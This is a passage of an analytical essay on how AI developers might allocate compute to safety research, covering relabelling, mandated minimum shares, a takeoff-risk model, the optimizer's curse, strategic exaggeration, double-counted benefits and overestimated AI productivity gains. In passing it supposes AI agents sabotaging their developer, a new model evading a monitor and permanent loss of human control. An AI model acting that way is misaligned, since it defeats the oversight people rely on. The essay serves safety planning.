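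Relabelling also weakens the allocator's position inside the company. A manager who has to reach 10% will welcome any team whose existing project can pass as safety work, because counting it raises the share without moving any chips. Giving a team 20 new units for a new idea raises the share by less and takes chips from someone else. The leak tests should get no credit on the basic score, because the company would have run them anyway.

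*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to count compute that would be harder to abuse. A company would log every workload with its chip-hours, its owner and, for research jobs, the code and data. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the workloads into capability work and everything else. Any work that improved capabilities would count as capability work, even if it also made models safer. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capability projects, sampled at random and weighted by compute. An outside auditor would verify the disclosure.

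The random draw is a good idea because it makes large-scale relabelling difficult to hide. If a fifth of the supposed non-capability compute were capability work, the chance that 30 draws would all miss it would be about 0.1%. If only 2% were mislabelled, the draws would all miss it more than half the time, but much less compute would be involved. These figures assume that a reader can recognise mislabelled work from the company's own description of it.

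Dean and Larsen's rule is stricter than Anthropic's, which puts mixed work under capability only when the two effects are equal. A project that is 80% about safety would count as safety work under Anthropic's rule but as capability work under theirs. Their rule would exclude a good deal of real safety research from the safety count. It might even exclude all work aimed at certain safety benchmarks, because those benchmarks track general capability so closely. This matters less for their purpose, which is to verify that a company has slowed its capability research.

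Neither rule would detect the relabelling by the company in the table, because tests for data leaks don't make a model more capable and so fall outside the capability category under both. To detect this kind of relabelling, an auditor would have to work out what the company would have done without a safety target, which workload logs don't record.

Measurement error may also make a small safety share hard to verify. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would fail against a company that tried to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. In their example of a company that isn't slowing down, capability work takes 66% of compute and research without capability effects takes 4%. If the error is six percentage points of all compute, the method can easily confirm that capability work has fallen from 66% to 20%, but it can't distinguish a company that uses 4% of its compute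 for safety research from one that uses 8%.

### Requiring a minimum

A minimum share would keep safety research from losing compute to other work each quarter, as Superalignment did. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use (cited in Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). A third is more than five times Anthropic's 6%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because a budget includes salaries and "ethical use" could cover a lot of work that Anthropic would not have counted.

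The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts how AI will develop, has a more detailed plan. Its paper *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the US government require developers to use, for example, at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. In its modelling, the group assumes that these minimums start once AI can fully automate software engineering.

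The group expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and it thinks a regulator would find it very difficult to separate the two, because the company knows far more about each project than the regulator does. It therefore proposes letting a company use its safety compute for nearly anything, as long as it publishes the results and, with some exceptions, the code. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay for all of it but share the benefit with all its competitors. An auditor would mainly need to check that the company had published.

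A company that must publish its safety experiments may keep its best production code out of them for fear of leaks, which would make the experiments less relevant to the models that matter. The AI Futures Project would therefore let companies withhold code that reveals a model's architecture, and let researchers ask an auditor for further exceptions case by case. It would also start with a minimum of around 5% of compute, low enough that little would be lost if companies in effect spent all of it on capabilities, and raise the minimum towards 25% once the rules seemed to work. The group is unsure about the details and considers another version competitive with this one. In that version, auditors would verify that the work is safety research and estimate how much the company gains from any capability insights.

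Requiring publication works well against capability research labelled as safety work, but it does much less to stop companies from counting safety work they would have done anyway. The company in the table would lose almost nothing by publishing its leak tests, and might even impress its customers, and it could then count all 60 units towards the minimum.

A minimum can also make a company allocate more compute to safety than it has good uses for. Suppose the law requires 250 units of safety compute and the company has received good proposals for 180. It must still allocate the other 70, so it will approve projects it would otherwise have refused, and perhaps give some teams more chips than they can use well. The plan allows the company to donate the surplus to outside non-profits, which would be better than wasting it. The company must still rank the proposals within the minimum, using the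 same doubtful estimates of benefit.

### Gan's model of who should give up the compute

More compute for safety means less for other uses. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model to work out whether the extra compute should come from serving customers or from capability research.

The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from when AI can automate coding to when it outperforms top experts at virtually everything. A lab gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. If it keeps to that split, the takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in a permanent loss of human control over AI. Both figures are inputs to the model, and they match a worked example in the AI Futures Project's plan, which the group gave "for the sake of example" while stressing how uncertain it was.

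A capable model carries some risk every month it is in use, because it has repeated opportunities to act against its developers' intentions. Each gain in capability adds some risk too, however slowly it comes, because training a stronger model is itself dangerous. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later risk, so a discovery in the second month of the takeoff reduces risk for sixteen months, compared with one month for a discovery in the seventeenth.

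The lab could double its safety share from 5% to 10% by taking compute from either customers or capability research. If it takes the compute from customers, their share falls from 45% to 40%, an 11% cut, and no new capability is delayed. If it takes the compute from capability research, that share falls from 50% to 45%. Gan assumes that the speed of research rises with the square root of its compute, so this 10% cut slows research by about 5%. Gan also assumes that the lab's compute doubles every six months. Under these assumptions, the takeoff ends about 18 days late.

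The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability arrives, but the lab also spends longer at each dangerous level. Customers wait longer for better models and for whatever else a finished takeoff would bring them.

How much customers lose from that wait depends on whether the chips that capability research no longer needs after the takeoff can be used to serve them. If all of those chips can switch immediately, the customers' share of compute jumps from 45% to 95%, and each day of delay postpones a large gain. If the chips suit only training, the customers' share stays at 45% and they lose little from a delay. Gan calculates that the extra safety compute should come from customers if their share after the takeoff will be above a threshold, which is 63.5% in the main version of the model. Below that threshold, capability research should contribute as well.

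Gan then adds a regulator, who tries to minimize the risk of catastrophe without letting customers lose more than 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff (about two months' worth) or letting any capability arrive more than 12 months late. Within those limits, taking compute from customers and spending more of it on safety early in the takeoff cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the risk starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Allowing the regulator to cut capability research as well lowers the risk by less than one additional percentage point in either case.

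The policy has nearly the same effect in both cases, although the probability of catastrophe falls by 24 percentage points in one (from 75% to 51%) and 11 in the other (from 25% to 14%). The model adds up the danger over the whole takeoff into a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). The policy roughly halves H in both cases, from about 1.39 to 0.71 and from about 0.29 to 0.15. This result depends on Gan's assumption that safety compute is productive, meaning that more of it reliably yields knowledge that makes AI less dangerous. David Robinson, formerly of OpenAI, thinks that nobody yet knows how to do alignment, and might not grant that assumption. Gan presents the results as a scenario built from judgements about risk, not as estimated probabilities.

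The advice about who should give up compute is less robust than the halving. If capability research takes more than about 64% of compute at the start, taking compute from research causes the smaller loss, even when customers could use every chip it frees. Gan notes that in one frontier lab's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. A regulator willing to let customers lose about a third of their services, rather than 11.5%, also reaches the opposite answer.

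The AI Futures Project would take the compute from capability research in any case, because its plan is meant to slow that research. Compared with Gan's starting split, its minimums take 45 percentage points from capability research and give 20 to safety and 25 to customers. In Gan's model, a lab that held capability research at 5% of compute from the start would finish the takeoff in about 33 months instead of 18, a delay of about 15 months, which exceeds the 12-month limit. But the AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would also advance capabilities, by as much as another 5% of compute for capability research would. With that effect included, the takeoff lasts about 28 months, which is within the limit. Whether the plan slows the takeoff enough or too much therefore depends partly on how much the safety research advances capabilities.

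The group's own concern about its plan is that reserving a constant share of compute for safety provides most of the extra time early in the takeoff, when models are weaker. The group would prefer to have that time late in the takeoff, when haste is most dangerous and AI systems can help more with safety work.

The model's one useful lesson for someone choosing between proposals is that early results are more valuable than late ones. It doesn't help decide which proposals to support, because it treats safety compute as a single quantity. An hour of chip time spent on a better monitor counts the same as an hour spent on reading an AI model's internals or on an idea that could never work. If a company ranks proposals poorly and half of its safety compute goes to useless projects, a 10% share will provide much less protection than the model predicts.

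### Where restricted compute goes

Gan quotes Anthropic describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which the company can direct to research, customers or internal use. OpenAI has published data on how quickly a company can reallocate such a pool. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have critical capabilities for cyberattacks, and it required the model to run in more secure research environments. Many Astra projects had to stop until their teams could move them to those environments.

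In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September report that preceded the autumn update. The allocation to other classes of model rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that for every 100 chips initially used in the reinforcement-learning work OpenAI analysed, Astra's allocation fell from about 25 to 10 and the other models' rose from about 75 to 87, leaving the total almost unchanged.

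OpenAI thinks the likely explanation is substitution, and its researchers also described finding other uses for compute that they could no longer use on Astra. The data cover one kind of training at one company, and they classify chips by model, so they don't show how much of the substitute work was about safety. A stricter restriction a few weeks earlier had a different effect. On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service that executed code for its training runs, then restored it with tight limits, and total reinforcement-learning compute fell sharply while teams reorganised their work. Researchers can switch to another model within a week, but that doesn't get around a restriction on tools that every model needs.

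When a company stops a dangerous project, the freed chips go to whatever it ranks next, which may well be more capability research on a slightly older model. Safety work benefits only if the company has already ranked it near the top. For example, when places in OpenAI's new secure environments were scarce in August, the company moved safety and alignment workloads first.

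## Why the winning estimate tends to be too high

A developer that reserves compute for safety still has to choose between proposals, often with little evidence beyond the proposers' own estimates of the benefits. The highest of those estimates will tend to be too high even if every proposer is honest and careful. Exaggeration makes this worse, as do two easy mistakes in estimating harm that never happens. Most of the theory comes from economics and statistics and concerns organisations in general, so applying it to AI developers is an inference.

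### Honest error

Suppose three safety projects would each avert exactly 20 units of harm, but the teams don't know this. Each team's estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, with a standard deviation of 10, so about two thirds of such estimates fall between 10 and 30. The allocator funds the project with the highest estimate. On average that estimate is 28.5, although the project averts only 20.

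Nobody exaggerated. By taking the highest figure, the allocator selected the team whose error happened to be the most flattering. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, gave the effect its name. It gets stronger as the number of options grows, as their figures show, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*:

| Number of equally good options | Average overstatement by the highest estimate, in standard deviations of the error |
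|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

With thirty options, the overstatement is about two standard deviations, according to a textbook passage quoted in Luke Muehlhauser's essay *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. A company that invites more proposals may well get better ideas, but it should trust the winning estimate less.

The proof doesn't require the options to be equally good. Call the project with the highest estimate W and the project that is truly best T. W's estimate is at least as high as T's, and W's true value is no higher than T's. So the error in W's estimate, meaning the estimate minus the true value, is at least as large as the error in T's. If the estimates are unbiased, T's error averages zero, so W's error averages zero or more.

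The effect shrinks when the projects differ a lot in quality, because the best one then tends to have the highest estimate. If three projects are one standard deviation of error apart, the winner's estimate is still too high by 0.54 standard deviations on average, and the allocator picks the best project 73% of the time. Smith and Winkler's original paper gave 0.22, which made the effect seem to shrink faster than it does, because of a simulation error that they fixed in a *Correction* (Smith and Winkler 2007). At three standard deviations apart, the overstatement falls to 0.07 and the allocator is right 98% of the time. Safety proposals are probably closer to the first case, since people can barely estimate their benefits at all.

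Shared errors also weaken the effect. Suppose two projects are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, in which case the allocator will pick a project with an inflated estimate. If the errors always go in the same direction, the chance is 50%, and the winner's estimate is right on average. Monitoring and data-filtering teams may both rely on the same guess about how often future models will attempt sabotage. A mistake in that guess has little effect on the choice between the two teams, but it distorts comparisons between them and other teams.

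In a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the curse makes the forecast too optimistic but doesn't mean the decision was bad. When all the estimates are equally reliable, the project with the highest one is still the best choice. The bias causes problems when someone uses the winning forecasts for another purpose. Suppose a company picks the project with the highest estimate out of three in each of five areas, and all fifteen projects are like the ones above. The forecasts for the five winners will add up to about 142 units, but the projects will avert 100. An executive who sets the total safety budget from that sum will expect too much. Product forecasts have the same bias, but companies can eventually detect it by comparing the forecasts with sales.

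When some estimates are much less reliable than others, picking the highest one can mean picking a worse option. A reader of Muehlhauser's essay illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One box held 50 coins and was labelled accurately. The other nine held 45 coins each, but their labels could be off by up to about 20 in either direction. Five of those labels were above 50, and the highest was 60, so someone who chose the box with the highest label would get 45 coins instead of 50.

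### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with what the allocator would have expected before seeing it. This is called *shrinkage*, because it pulls estimates towards an average. If true values and errors both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the formula is:

corrected estimate = prior mean + [prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)] × (estimate − prior mean)

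The prior mean is the average true benefit of similar proposals. The prior variance measures how much their true benefits differ, and the error variance measures how far such estimates tend to be from the true benefit. (A variance is the square of a standard deviation.) The fraction in square brackets is the weight the estimate should get. An estimate without error gets a weight of 1 and is left unchanged. As the error grows, the weight falls towards zero, and the allocator comes closer to treating the project as average.

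In the earlier example, the proposers estimated the benefits of A (monitoring), B (model internals) and C (training data) at 30, 40 and 25. Suppose the prior has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10. The monitoring team knows its subject well, so the error in its estimate has a standard deviation of 5. Nobody has tried B's method, so the error in B's estimate has a standard deviation of 20.

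| Proposal | Raw estimate | Standard deviation of error | Weight | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, monitoring | 30 | 5 | 100 ÷ 125 = 0.8 | 28 |
| B, model internals | 40 | 20 | 100 ÷ 500 = 0.2 | 24 |
| C, training data | 25 | 10 | 100 ÷ 200 = 0.5 | 22.5 |

After the correction, A ranks first instead of B. An allocator who funded B on the raw figure would expect 40 and, on average, get 24. On these assumptions, there is still about a one in three chance that B would avert more harm than A.

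The result also depends on the inputs. B would win if its error had a standard deviation below about 12. It would also win if the average proposal were worth more than about 27 instead of 20, because B's estimate would then shrink towards a higher figure. Ben-Haim, an engineer who studies decisions under uncertainty, questions where evaluators would get these distributions.

Companies that run thousands of online experiments can get the figures needed for shrinkage from past results. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) examine the bias that arises when a company uses the same experiments both to choose a product change and to measure its effect. The measured effects come out too high, and the bias grows with the noise in the data. They tested their own version of shrinkage at Meta and found that it reduced the bias more than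 existing methods. This is good evidence that the technique works inside a large technology company, but Meta could measure the results of its product changes, and it would have no such record for averted harm.

An AI developer could still get a sense of how large the errors are by asking two people to estimate the same proposal separately. If their estimates typically differ by 20 or more on projects like B and by about 5 on projects like A, the allocator knows to shrink B's figure more. This won't reveal mistakes that both people make. But the allocator doesn't need precise variances to improve the ranking. Shrinkage wouldn't change the order if all the estimates were equally reliable, so the allocator mainly needs to know which ones are much less reliable than the rest.

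### The case for untried ideas

Shrinkage seems to penalise originality. A new method has an uncertain estimate because nobody has tried it, so it loses to the familiar monitor. It then remains untried, and its estimate is just as uncertain the next year. This is a serious objection in a field whose main problems may need ideas that don't exist yet.

The allocator may be using the wrong prior for B. If new research methods vary more in value than ordinary safety projects, with a few enormous successes among many failures, they should have a larger prior variance. Doubling B's prior standard deviation to 20 raises its weight to 0.5 and its corrected estimate to 30, putting it ahead of A. The allocator should look for evidence from earlier research of this kind before making the change, because anyone proposing a high-risk project would benefit from it.

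Trying B also has value because the company learns something it can use later. If the company could discover B's true benefit before choosing, it would switch from A to B whenever B was worth more than 28. Averaged over all the possibilities, being able to switch is worth about 1.9 units. Discovering A's true benefit would be worth only about 0.5, because A's estimate is already fairly reliable. A cheap pilot of B may therefore be worth funding even though B isn't the best project to fund in full. If the company expects to face ten similar choices, the same knowledge could be worth up to ten times as much.

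No pilot would reveal that much. It might show that the method works on a small model, but not how much harm it would prevent on a large one. A pilot that is too small may show nothing, as with the underfunded experiments at OpenAI.

Scoring this learning value separately is better than letting proposers add it to the benefit estimate, because an allocator who sees a benefit estimate of 40 can't otherwise tell whether the team expects to avert that much harm or mainly hopes to learn something. One commenter on Muehlhauser's essay suggested a similar division for research planning, in which planners give extra attention to promising but uncertain options while investigating, then penalise any remaining uncertainty when making the final choice.

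### Exaggeration without a penalty

So far, we have assumed that teams report what they believe. But they also want the chips, and since nobody observes the averted harm, a team that doubles its estimate is unlikely to get caught.

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed how much an informed person can convey to a decision maker when their interests differ and lying carries no penalty. In their model, the informed person can credibly report only which of several broad ranges the truth falls in, and the ranges get broader as the two people's interests diverge.

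Suppose a project's true benefit is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and the team wants the allocator to act as if it were 10 higher. If the allocator believed exact figures, the team would always add 10, so the allocator can't trust exact figures. But the team can credibly say "below 30" or "above 30", and the allocator would then assume a benefit of 15 or 65, the midpoints of the two bands. A team whose project is worth exactly 30 would like the allocator to assume 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has no reason to prefer either message. Teams with worse projects prefer to say "below 30", and teams with better ones prefer to say "above 30". If the team wanted only 5 extra, the allocator could distinguish three bands. If it wanted 25 or more, the allocator would learn nothing from the report.

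At one extreme, a team that only wants as many chips as possible would send whichever report brought the most, however good or bad its project was, so the allocator would learn nothing from the report. At the other extreme, both sides want the same thing, and full honesty is possible, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. Safety staff at an AI company are somewhere in between. They generally want to prevent harm, and a wasted grant leaves less for everybody's safety work, but most of them also think their own project is more important than the allocator thinks it is.

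Lying is rarely without consequences for the liar, either. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by the economist Navin Kartik, treats claims people can lie about without consequence and claims that can be fully verified as the two ends of a continuum. Different parts of a safety proposal fall at different points on it. A monitoring team is much more likely to be caught inventing a count of blocked actions, which a colleague can check against the logs, than inventing an estimate of the harm its work will prevent in 2029.

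### Equal and unequal inflation

If the corrected figures of 28, 24 and 22.5 are the true benefits, exaggerating them all by the same proportion would not change their order. Adding the same amount to each project's benefit is certain to preserve the order only when costs are equal. For example, a small project that averts 12 units at half the cost scores 24, below A's 28. If both teams add 10 to their benefits, the small project scores 44 and A scores 38.

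Teams won't all exaggerate equally, because it costs some of them more than others. A careful researcher who expects to spend ten years in the field has a reputation to lose. Someone who plans to leave in the spring has less to worry about, and an enthusiast may not realise that the estimate is too high. Assume that a team's inflation rises in proportion to what it stands to gain and falls in proportion to what exaggeration costs it. Let exaggeration cost team B half as much as team A, and team C a quarter as much:

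| Proposal | True benefit | Report at ordinary stakes | Report at doubled stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| B | 24 | 26 | 28 |
| C | 22.5 | 26.5 | 30.5 |

At ordinary stakes, C overtakes B but A still wins. When the stakes double, C comes first, although it is the worst of the three and no project has changed. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows more generally that as the stakes rise, people's signals reveal more about how easily they can game the system and less about the quality the observer wants to measure. The stakes are high at a company short of chips, where losing a funding round can end a project.

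Shrinkage doesn't solve this, and it gives proposers a second number to misstate. If team B says that its error has a standard deviation of 10 instead of 20, the weight on its estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and its corrected estimate rises from 24 to 30. B then beats A without changing its benefit estimate. The allocator should therefore get the error from a source other than the proposers, such as the gap between two independent assessments.

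A stronger response is to rely on the reports less than seems right. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) describes a decision maker who responds strongly to people's data, which encourages them to manipulate it and makes it less informative. Near the best response, responding a little less loses very little accuracy, and it improves the data by making manipulation less rewarding. The decision maker has to commit to this in advance, though. When the reports become more honest, the decision maker will be tempted to trust them fully, and next time the teams will expect that and exaggerate again.

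### Influence activities

Besides inflating their estimates, proposers can try to win by booking meetings with executives, polishing slides, finding allies and choosing projects that the allocator already likes. In a chapter of Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts call the resulting losses influence costs. Employees lose working time, the allocator makes worse decisions because of distorted information, and the organisation spends further resources trying to prevent both.

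In their example, the US Congress faces the same problem with military budgets. Rivalry between the services, career ambition and real concern for national security all motivate requests for money. Congress can't tell how much each contributes, so it doesn't know how much to correct for bias. A safety team may have just as many motives for requesting chips, all sincerely felt.

An allocator who announces that lobbying will have no effect will find it hard to keep that promise, because lobbying often contains useful information. In a simple example, a company's safety projects avert 100 units of harm if the teams spend all their time working. If the allocator is open to persuasion, the teams spend 6% of their time on it, which lowers the total to 94. What they say improves the choice of projects by 4%, which raises the total to about 98. The company would have had the full 100 if the allocator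 never listened and the teams knew it. But once the teams have prepared their case, the 6% is gone, and the allocator can get 98 by listening or 94 by refusing. A sensible allocator therefore listens, and because the teams expect this, they lobby again next quarter.

This is why an allocator can benefit from giving up some discretion beforehand, for instance by accepting only written proposals in a fixed format and hearing no appeals between rounds. By contrast, each request for OpenAI's "flex" compute between budget meetings was another chance to persuade an executive. If the Superalignment team's compute did get scarcer after it lost Sutskever, influence seems to have mattered there.

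Giving up discretion has drawbacks. Milgrom and Roberts accept that a company that restricts communication will sometimes decide badly because it ignores available information, and that valued employees may leave. If a monitoring team discovers mid-quarter that a new model evades its monitor, nobody would want the allocator to refuse to hear about it. But any exception for urgent news gives every team a reason to call its news urgent.

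Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, suggests that strict rules do the least harm in decisions that matter a lot to the employees but little to the organisation. The choice between B and C nearly fits that description. With B at 24 and C at 22.5, the company loses little by choosing the wrong one, but the losing team may spend the next year on something else. A mechanical rule would spare both teams weeks of lobbying over a difference of 1.5 units.

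In another 1988 paper, Milgrom and Roberts compare three ways to discourage influence activities. An organisation can limit who takes part in decisions, change its criteria to favour people who do their productive work well, or pay people directly to spend their time as the organisation wants. They conclude that an efficient organisation tries the first two before using pay. For safety teams, changing the criteria would mean giving weight to what a team delivered last time, provided someone had checked that work.

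### Several projects claiming the same averted harm

Because safety projects overlap, their benefit estimates can add up to too much even if every team is honest and every figure accurate.

Suppose that sabotage by the company's own agents would cause 100 units of expected harm. A monitor would prevent half of it. Cleaner training data would prevent 40% and so would a more secure computing environment. Each figure is correct for a company that adopts that one measure and no other. If the measures work independently and the company adopts them in this order, the totals look like this:

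| Measure | Harm averted on its own | Harm averted when added to those above |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 50 | 50 |
| Cleaner training data | 40 | 20 |
| Secure environment | 40 | 12 |
| **Total** | **130** | **82** |

The teams claim to avert 130 units of harm in total, but there are only 100 units to avert. The true total is 82, because the data filter acts only on the 50 units left by the monitor, and the secure environment acts only on the 30 left after the monitor and the filter.

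Double counting can also change which projects win. Suppose a fourth proposal, to protect model weights from theft, would avert 25 units of an unrelated harm. It ranks last on the teams' figures. But if the company has already funded the monitor and can afford one more project, the fourth proposal is the best choice, because it would avert 25 units and the other two only 20 each. An allocator who ranked all four once and funded the top two would pass it over. To avoid this, the allocator has to pick one project, re-estimate the others and then pick again.

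Independence is also an assumption. The data filter may add the full 40 if it stops subtle attempts that get past the monitor, but almost nothing if it mostly stops crude sabotage that the monitor would have caught anyway. To find out which, the monitoring and data teams would need to compare the failures they prevent, and they have little reason to do so while competing for the same chips. The project that the company funds first also gets credit for the overlap.

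### Risk compensation

Benefit estimates usually assume that the developer's behaviour won't change, but a company that feels safer may take more risk, an effect known as *risk compensation*. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously.

Suppose a developer's agents together carry a 2% yearly chance of a serious incident, and a monitor halves the risk from each agent. The monitoring team claims a reduction of one percentage point. If the company then runs 50% more agents, the risk rises to 1.5%, which erases half the claimed benefit. If it instead doubles the number of agents, the risk returns to 2%. The company gets twice as much work done, but the monitor has not reduced the total risk.

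A safety measure can even increase the total risk. A company might refuse to use a model while the chance of disaster is 10%, then go ahead when a new safeguard reduces it to 5%. The safeguard's designers would say they had halved the risk, but they raised it from zero to 5%, because the company would not have used the model without the safeguard. The effect of the secure environments that OpenAI required for Astra in August 2026 likewise depends on what the company would have done without them. They averted a lot of risk if OpenAI would soon have run Astra without protection, but allowed some if it really would have left the Astra projects stopped.

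Risk compensation isn't always large. A company may have no use for twice as many agents, or customers and regulators may limit what it can do with them. It also depends on how effective executives believe a safeguard is, so an inflated estimate can therefore increase the risk. If the monitor reduces the risk per agent by a quarter, but its team has persuaded the company that the reduction is half, executives may double the number of agents and think the yearly risk is still 2%. It would actually be 3%, which is higher than if nobody had built the monitor.

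## How far people misjudge their own projects

The allocator can receive the same inflated estimate from someone who is sincerely optimistic and someone who is lying, but the two call for different remedies. The threat of an audit might stop someone who expects a project to avert 24 units of harm from reporting 40, but it won't change the estimate of someone who sincerely expects 40. To tell the two apart, researchers study people who have nothing to gain from exaggerating, or run experiments in which the researchers themselves know the truth. No AI developer is known to have compared its safety teams' estimates with the harm their work averted. The closest evidence concerns how much AI tools help engineers, a question that those at AI companies face every day.

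### Programmers and their AI tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run at METR. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The tasks took about two hours each on average. The programmers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI tools. For each task, a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use the tools, mainly a code editor running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

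Tasks took the programmers 19% longer on average when they could use AI. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

They had recorded their own hours, so they knew roughly how long the work had taken. They misjudged how long it would have taken otherwise. A safety team makes the same kind of judgement when it estimates how much harm would occur without its work, but it has no randomized comparison to correct its estimate.

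Dishonesty probably doesn't explain the programmers' error. METR paid them $150 an hour whatever the result, and they didn't have to use the AI tools if they thought them useless. Outside experts, who had no stake in the tasks, were further off. Economists predicted that the tools would cut the time taken by 39%, and machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

The slowdown itself is out of date. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten programmers who had returned from the first trial and 4% less for the 47 new ones, although both results are compatible with no effect. METR considers these figures weak evidence, and probably underestimates of the speedup, because many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because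 they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

So the people who believed most strongly in the tools were the most likely to drop out of the test. A company could have the same problem when it tests a safeguard. The team that built it, and perhaps everyone else, may have good reasons to refuse to run the agents without it for a month, and then the company wouldn't learn how much the safeguard helped.

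### Anthropic's fourfold gain

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams about Mythos Preview, then its strongest model. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with it as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic calls the general picture plausible but expects the true gain was somewhat lower. It suspects many respondents had not thought carefully about possible biases or what the question meant, and cites METR's findings on overestimates.

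No one has measured the true gain, so the size of the error is itself a matter of estimates. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, worked from Anthropic's report that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. Coding is only part of research. If it took up half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model gives:

gain in research output = (growth in code output)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

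AI also tends to write more lines for the same function. If it writes 1.83 times as many, a rough figure from METR's first trial, then useful code has grown only 4.4-fold and the gain falls to about 2.1. Kwa settles on about 2.5 and notes that colleagues at METR disagree. Any help AI gives outside coding would raise the estimate.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, gives a lower guess of about 1.55. The staff overstated their output by a factor of 1.6 if Kwa is right, or 2.6 if Redwood Research is right. But the comparison isn't quite fair to the staff, because the three numbers may describe different things. Redwood Research uses a demanding measure, which is how much faster every employee would have to work, in meetings as well as in code, for the company to be equally happy without AI. An employee could truthfully say that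 last week's tasks would have taken four times as long by hand and still not be worth four employees, since nobody would have bothered with half of those tasks without AI.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how much AI increased the speed of their work and the value of what they produced, and found that the wording of the question mattered a great deal. The median answer was threefold for speed, but between 1.4-fold and twofold for value, depending on how the question was put. Speed and value can differ because, for example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the project hardly needed one.

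Even the answers about value may be too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial, so knowing about a bias could partly correct it. But the survey can't establish that, because the staff may equally have overcorrected, or do work that AI helps with less. The respondents were also far from a random sample, as only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

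METR recommends that companies ask managers or productivity researchers, not just the people whose productivity is in question. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) had already concluded that the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. A safety case that relies on what staff believe about their own work has the same problems.

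### Authors and their papers

Machine-learning researchers have also made many forecasts about their own projects that can be checked against the outcomes. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, asked authors how likely each of their submitted papers was to be accepted, and told them that the conference had accepted about 21% of papers over the previous four years. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) analysed 9,907 answers in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*. The median prediction was 70%, while the conference accepted 25.8% of papers.

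Papers given up to about a 35% chance of acceptance got in roughly as often as their authors expected. Above that, the prediction had no relation to the result, so an author who answered 90% did no better than one who answered 50%. Most predictions were in this higher range, and more than one in twenty authors gave their paper a 100% chance.

Experience helped only a little. One way to score such forecasts is to square the gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for acceptance, 0 for rejection) and average the results, so a lower score is better. If a quarter of papers get in, someone who predicts 25% every time scores 0.19. Authors whom the conference had invited to review papers scored 0.36, and those invited to oversee reviewers scored 0.33. Both groups would have forecast better by predicting the acceptance rate every time, even though they had seen many rejections.

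Authors did have some sense of how their own papers compared. When an author submitted two papers and only one was accepted, 66% of the time it was the one the author had ranked higher, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. So a team's ranking of its own projects may deserve more trust than the percentages it assigns to them.

Sincere optimism seems a better explanation for most of the gap than deliberate exaggeration. The organisers promised authors that reviewers and co-authors would not see their answers and that the answers could not affect decisions. As Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge, an author who feared a leak would still have had a reason to give a high answer. But a leak was unlikely, and a lie would have gained the author little. Only 27% of the possible answers came in, although the papers they covered succeeded at about the same rate as the rest.

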